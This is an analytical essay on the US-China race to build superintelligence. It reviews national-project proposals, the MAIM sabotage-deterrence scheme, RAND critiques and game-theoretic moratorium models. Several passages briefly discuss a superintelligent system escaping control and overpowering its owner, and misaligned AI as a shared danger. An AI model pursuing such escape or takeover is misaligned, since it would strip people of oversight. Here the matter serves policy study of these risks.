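A national law could slow every American frontier developer at once, but no authority can impose the same law on the United States and China. If one government breaks an agreement, the other can't take it to court. It can only protest, retaliate or break the agreement too. Governments also have spy agencies, armed forces and the power to make research secret, and they may fear losing the race more than companies do.

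Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania and RAND, expects the AGI race to intensify as part of the wider rivalry between the United States and China. AI makes it hard for them to judge each other's strength, because analysts can count planes and missiles, but tests of AI are imprecise and often misleading. Rendall and colleagues warn that two states could therefore go to war, each believing it would win. For example, one might not know that hackers had already compromised its systems. A race could also lead governments to automate more military decisions, leaving people less time to think in a crisis. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

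### The case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for an American project to build superintelligence in 2024. He expected superintelligence to give its owner military dominance and feared that a dictatorship could use it to stay in power permanently. He also argued that winning would make AI safer, because a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on alignment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. For example, a country 12 months ahead could pause for six months and still finish first, but a country two months ahead could not.

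In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The commission generally defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but added that they would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission and an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

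US politicians were receptive to the idea. Axios (2025) reported broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, and Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reported that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race the "new Manhattan Project" in March 2025. But a government can try to stay ahead in AI generally, through better chips, cheaper electricity and wider use, without starting a project to build superintelligence.

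### Why a project could provoke an attack

The most direct reply to the commission came a month later from Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions behind a national project: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They then argue that, if both are true, racing defeats its own purpose.

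If China believed that an American superintelligence could disable its nuclear deterrent, it would have a reason to attack the project before it was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. Better security could prevent China from stealing the research and erasing the American lead, but an attack may then be China's only way to stop the project.

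Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this danger. China might not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have less reason to race. The United States might hide its project, but it would struggle to conceal the data centres, energy use and supply chains. Or China might hold off from attacking because it thought it could win the race, but the race would then be close, and neither side would have time for safety. Aschenbrenner's plan has the same difficulty, since a lead long enough to allow time for safety could also be long enough to frighten a rival into attacking.

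A race would also make losing control of AI more likely. Superintelligence would probably be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, because rivals could otherwise catch up. Fast improvement would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system, and a system that could defeat foreign armies could probably defeat its owner's too. Even if the system remained under control, the few people directing it would have a similar advantage over the rest of their own country. They could use the system to stage a coup, so an American project might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

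The prediction of an attack is probably the least certain part of the argument. Katzke and Futerman cite the Intelligence Rising games, in which teams that fell behind regularly turned to military conflict, but players don't face the consequences of a real war. Rendall and colleagues argue that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over seemingly harmless computing. A government might still take the risk if it saw clear evidence of an intelligence explosion, just as the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could also make a crisis there more dangerous.

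### Racing because the rival might

Katzke and Futerman also show how a government could rationally choose to build a system it considered dangerous. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. Building therefore looks safer. But if an American project also had a 12 percent chance of provoking an equally disastrous war, the total risk of building would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.88, or about 21 percent, and holding back would be slightly safer.

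They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, one state gets 2 and the other gets 0, and the game is a trust dilemma only if the state that races gets the 2. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* then expects 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is at least 1/9, or about 11 percent. If each state got only 3 when both held back, *p* would need to be at least 50 percent.

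This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections need not be perfect. They cite arms control research, which finds that treaties work best when inspectors can distinguish a weapon from civilian technology and when the economy does not depend on the weapon. Inspectors can then check compliance without learning many other secrets. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need unusually large data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product.

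That was easier to believe in 2024 than now. AI companies use their chips both to serve customers and to train stronger models, and outsiders can't easily tell the two uses apart. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would also become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or build superintelligence with much less computing power.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

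A proposal from 2025 would use the threat of attack to prevent the race. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now of Meta. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It would work in four steps:

1. Each state uses its intelligence agencies to watch rival AI projects.
2. It warns rivals which developments it would treat as a threat to its survival. The main one is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help.
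3. If a rival seems to be making a bid for dominance, the state interferes and threatens to do more. It might begin with covert operations that spoil training runs and end with physical attacks on data centres.
4. Because each state expects such interference, both hold back. They also have reason to accept inspections, which could gradually replace spying.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other in return. But a state following MAIM would disable a rival's project before the rival could use the result, rather than retaliate after an attack. The threat can therefore work even if the victim would not know who sabotaged the project.

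Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that sabotage is likely whether or not governments adopt their deterrence proposal, because states will already want to disrupt a rival close to superintelligence. They think warnings, gradual escalation and inspections would make sabotage less dangerous than a surprise attack.

### What RAND's researchers doubted

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal and its consequences for AI policy. According to Semafor, RAND experts objected that, because of cloud computing, a project is unlikely to have a few central sites that a rival could easily destroy. They added that states had struggled to track the progress of their rivals' nuclear programmes, and that software would be even harder to track.

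Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI is vulnerable today. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that a state would struggle to bury them. Most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of advanced chips for months or years. This is a good argument about today's largest training runs, but it doesn't answer the objection that a developer could divide its work among many sites, or that a better method could reduce the computing it needs.

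They accept that hidden progress makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. But a policy of early sabotage makes a false alarm more dangerous. If an intelligence agency has a 5 percent chance each quarter of wrongly reporting a bid for dominance, the chance of at least one false alarm over three years is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. Starting with mild interference would limit the damage, but only if the rival recognised it as mild.

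The RAND researchers also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, because a state that stops its project loses much the same thing as it would if a rival destroyed it. Suppose a project costs 20, success is worth 100, and sabotage would stop it 70 percent of the time. Continuing is worth 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10, so the state continues. If successful sabotage also did 20 worth of other damage, continuing would be worth 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −4, and the threat would work. But more destructive sabotage is also more likely to start a war.

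Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it did not stop a determined state. That state would have to spend money protecting its project, and might choose a less dangerous method to avoid sabotage. If it ignored every warning, others would at least know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would continue if it expected such a strong response.

### Where to draw the line

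Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, because a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. *Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the MAIM proposal does not meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence. One concern is that AI could go from automated research to superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival had time to respond.

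Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this period at months to years. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals, for example, have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

The comparison is only partly reassuring. Everyone would notice a national power failure, but automated research may arrive gradually and out of sight, as Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research suggests. A foreign government would have to decide when the change became a threat, probably with worse information than Anthropic had.

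Deterrence is also unlikely to last indefinitely. *Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence might slow AI but could not permanently stop it. If projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that situation would be very unstable. MAIM would therefore be most useful for gaining time to negotiate an agreement with inspections.

### Making second place easier to survive

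Some RAND researchers would rather make winning less important. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States become resilient enough to withstand a rival's early success, which would also make it less dependent on winning a sprint to AGI. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

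Another RAND study finds that even a modest advantage in resilience could let a country that loses the sprint pull ahead later, if AI incidents damage infrastructure, supply chains or labour markets. A government can also improve its resilience without trusting anyone. But resilience helps less if superintelligence gives the winner overwhelming power almost immediately, the case that most worries supporters of a national project.

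### When a pause is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of two states to examine when self-interest would favour a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state chooses once whether to race or pause. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control and causing a catastrophe for both. A state that pauses creates no such risk.

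The result depends on four variables:

- the gap in capability between the two states;
- *W*, the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the loser gets nothing;
- *C*, the cost of losing control, where a safe win is worth 1;
- σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A higher σ means that capability and speed do less to decide who wins.

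Let *P* be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state should pause too when

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1.

If its rival races, the state should pause anyway when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

Suppose the states are level, W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice, but a state that races while the other pauses has an 82 percent chance. The table shows a state's expected payoff at three values of C.

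| What happens | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the states face a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 5, they face a stag hunt. When C is 10, pausing is better even if the rival races. The outcome changes at C ≈ 1.6 and again at C ≈ 8.9.

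If winning brings a smaller advantage, both thresholds are lower, which supports the case for resilience. Greater uncertainty also lowers them, because racing then does less to improve a state's chance of winning.

| Two level states | Pause if the rival pauses: C above | Pause even if the rival races: C above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

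If one state is far enough ahead, it may pause while the other races. With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a capability gap of 0.2, this happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader's chance of winning falls from 88 to 62 percent, but it accepts this because it fears a catastrophe more than losing. The follower races because it would otherwise have only a 12 percent chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion".

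### What the moratorium model leaves out

The word "pause" is misleading here, because the model always ends with one state building superintelligence. If both states pause, they agree to take every precaution, and one of them still wins, but without any risk of catastrophe. The model doesn't cover a permanent ban, which would have different payoffs because neither state would get the prize.

A pause would also be less attractive if it did not make AI completely safe. If the winner still had a 5 percent chance of losing control after pausing, and racing gave the same advantage in speed, the 1.6 threshold would rise to about 2.7.

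Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent risk on surveys of AI researchers. But those surveys covered the danger of AI in general, while the risk in the model should be only the extra danger that comes from racing. The model also leaves out the possibility that the loser builds its own superintelligence later, or that elections change a government's priorities. Two of the seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, although this doesn't affect the algebra.

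Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging, which would make a moratorium more likely. As evidence, they cite polls, open letters, the creation of government safety institutes, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, and the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed in November 2023. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump has since revoked Biden's order. A government can also worry about AI without thinking a catastrophe would be several times as bad as victory would be good.

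Root's June 2026 analysis for RAND starts from a more pessimistic position. It models the United States and China as choosing between cooperation and sabotage, and both choose sabotage even though cooperation would give them the most economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated encounters or pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry worse. Repeated encounters often help rivals cooperate, but here a breakthrough could leave the loser unable to punish cheating.

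Root then adds cumulative dangers that both countries share, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems. These could create conditions for cooperation to limit that spread. Both his result and the moratorium model imply that a large enough shared danger can make cooperation rational. They differ on what happens otherwise, because Root's states attack each other's projects, while those in the moratorium model can only choose their own speed and safety. If Root is right, the sabotage in MAIM might become routine instead of remaining a threat.

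### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues find that China's public statements and actions do not obviously suggest that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a race between the two countries is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

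China's official plans are ambitious, but they don't make clear whether it is racing to build superintelligence. Its target of leading the world in AI by 2030 does not mention superintelligence. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on spreading AI through industry, science and public services, with targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The government would have less reason to prioritize wide adoption if it expected a single breakthrough to decide the competition.

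Chinese companies' behaviour is mixed evidence about whether their government is racing to build superintelligence. DeepSeek and others let anyone download many of their models, which would be strange if the government considered them the basis of a decisive weapon. But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Alibaba's plans do not prove that the government has the same aim, though the state could take control of a successful project later.

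Public evidence also can't rule out a secret programme. Outsiders can't inspect China's largest data centres, so the failure to find one is less reassuring. For now, there is much stronger evidence that China wants to lead in AI than that it is racing to build superintelligence.

American companies have a commercial interest in describing the race as close. In March 2025 OpenAI told the Trump administration that America would effectively lose if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data while American companies could not train on copyrighted material. Anthropic called for tighter export controls on chips. Either policy might be justified, but both would help the companies that proposed them. Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying with earlier cases in which groups exaggerated foreign threats. The American missile gap shows how expensive such a mistake can be. If the United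 States acts as though China is racing, China may decide that it has to race.

### American policy and talks with China

The Trump administration has described AI as a race since it published its AI action plan, *Winning the Race*, in 2025. The administration promised to remove unnecessary regulation and seeks "global AI dominance". In September 2026 Trump said the United States was leading China and would continue to lead. That month's White House Accord is a voluntary agreement with American companies, so it places no limits on Chinese ones.

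The administration's actions have been less consistent. It has repeatedly loosened controls on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If it believed that a few months' lead would decide who dominated the world, it probably wouldn't let its rival buy the hardware to catch up. The sales suggest that Washington also values Nvidia's revenue, or doesn't fully believe its own talk of a race.

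The two governments have discussed narrower dangers. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI risks, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement set a useful precedent, but it was easy to make because neither country was giving up a weapon it wanted. Compliance would also be hard to verify. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, especially a weaker state that feared losing its ability to retaliate.

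An agreement on superintelligence would require much more of both sides. They would have to accept limits on technology that their economies increasingly use, and allow enough inspection to detect cheating without revealing military secrets. Proposals include a worldwide moratorium, an international regulator and a single international project, similar to the plans for controlling atomic energy that failed in the 1940s. Better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make any of these proposals harder to enforce.

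Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if these proposals fail. It would give whichever country finished first a better chance of controlling its system, and neither would have to slow down or trust the other's promises. But some alignment research also makes models more capable, so each government would still have to decide which results to share with its rival.
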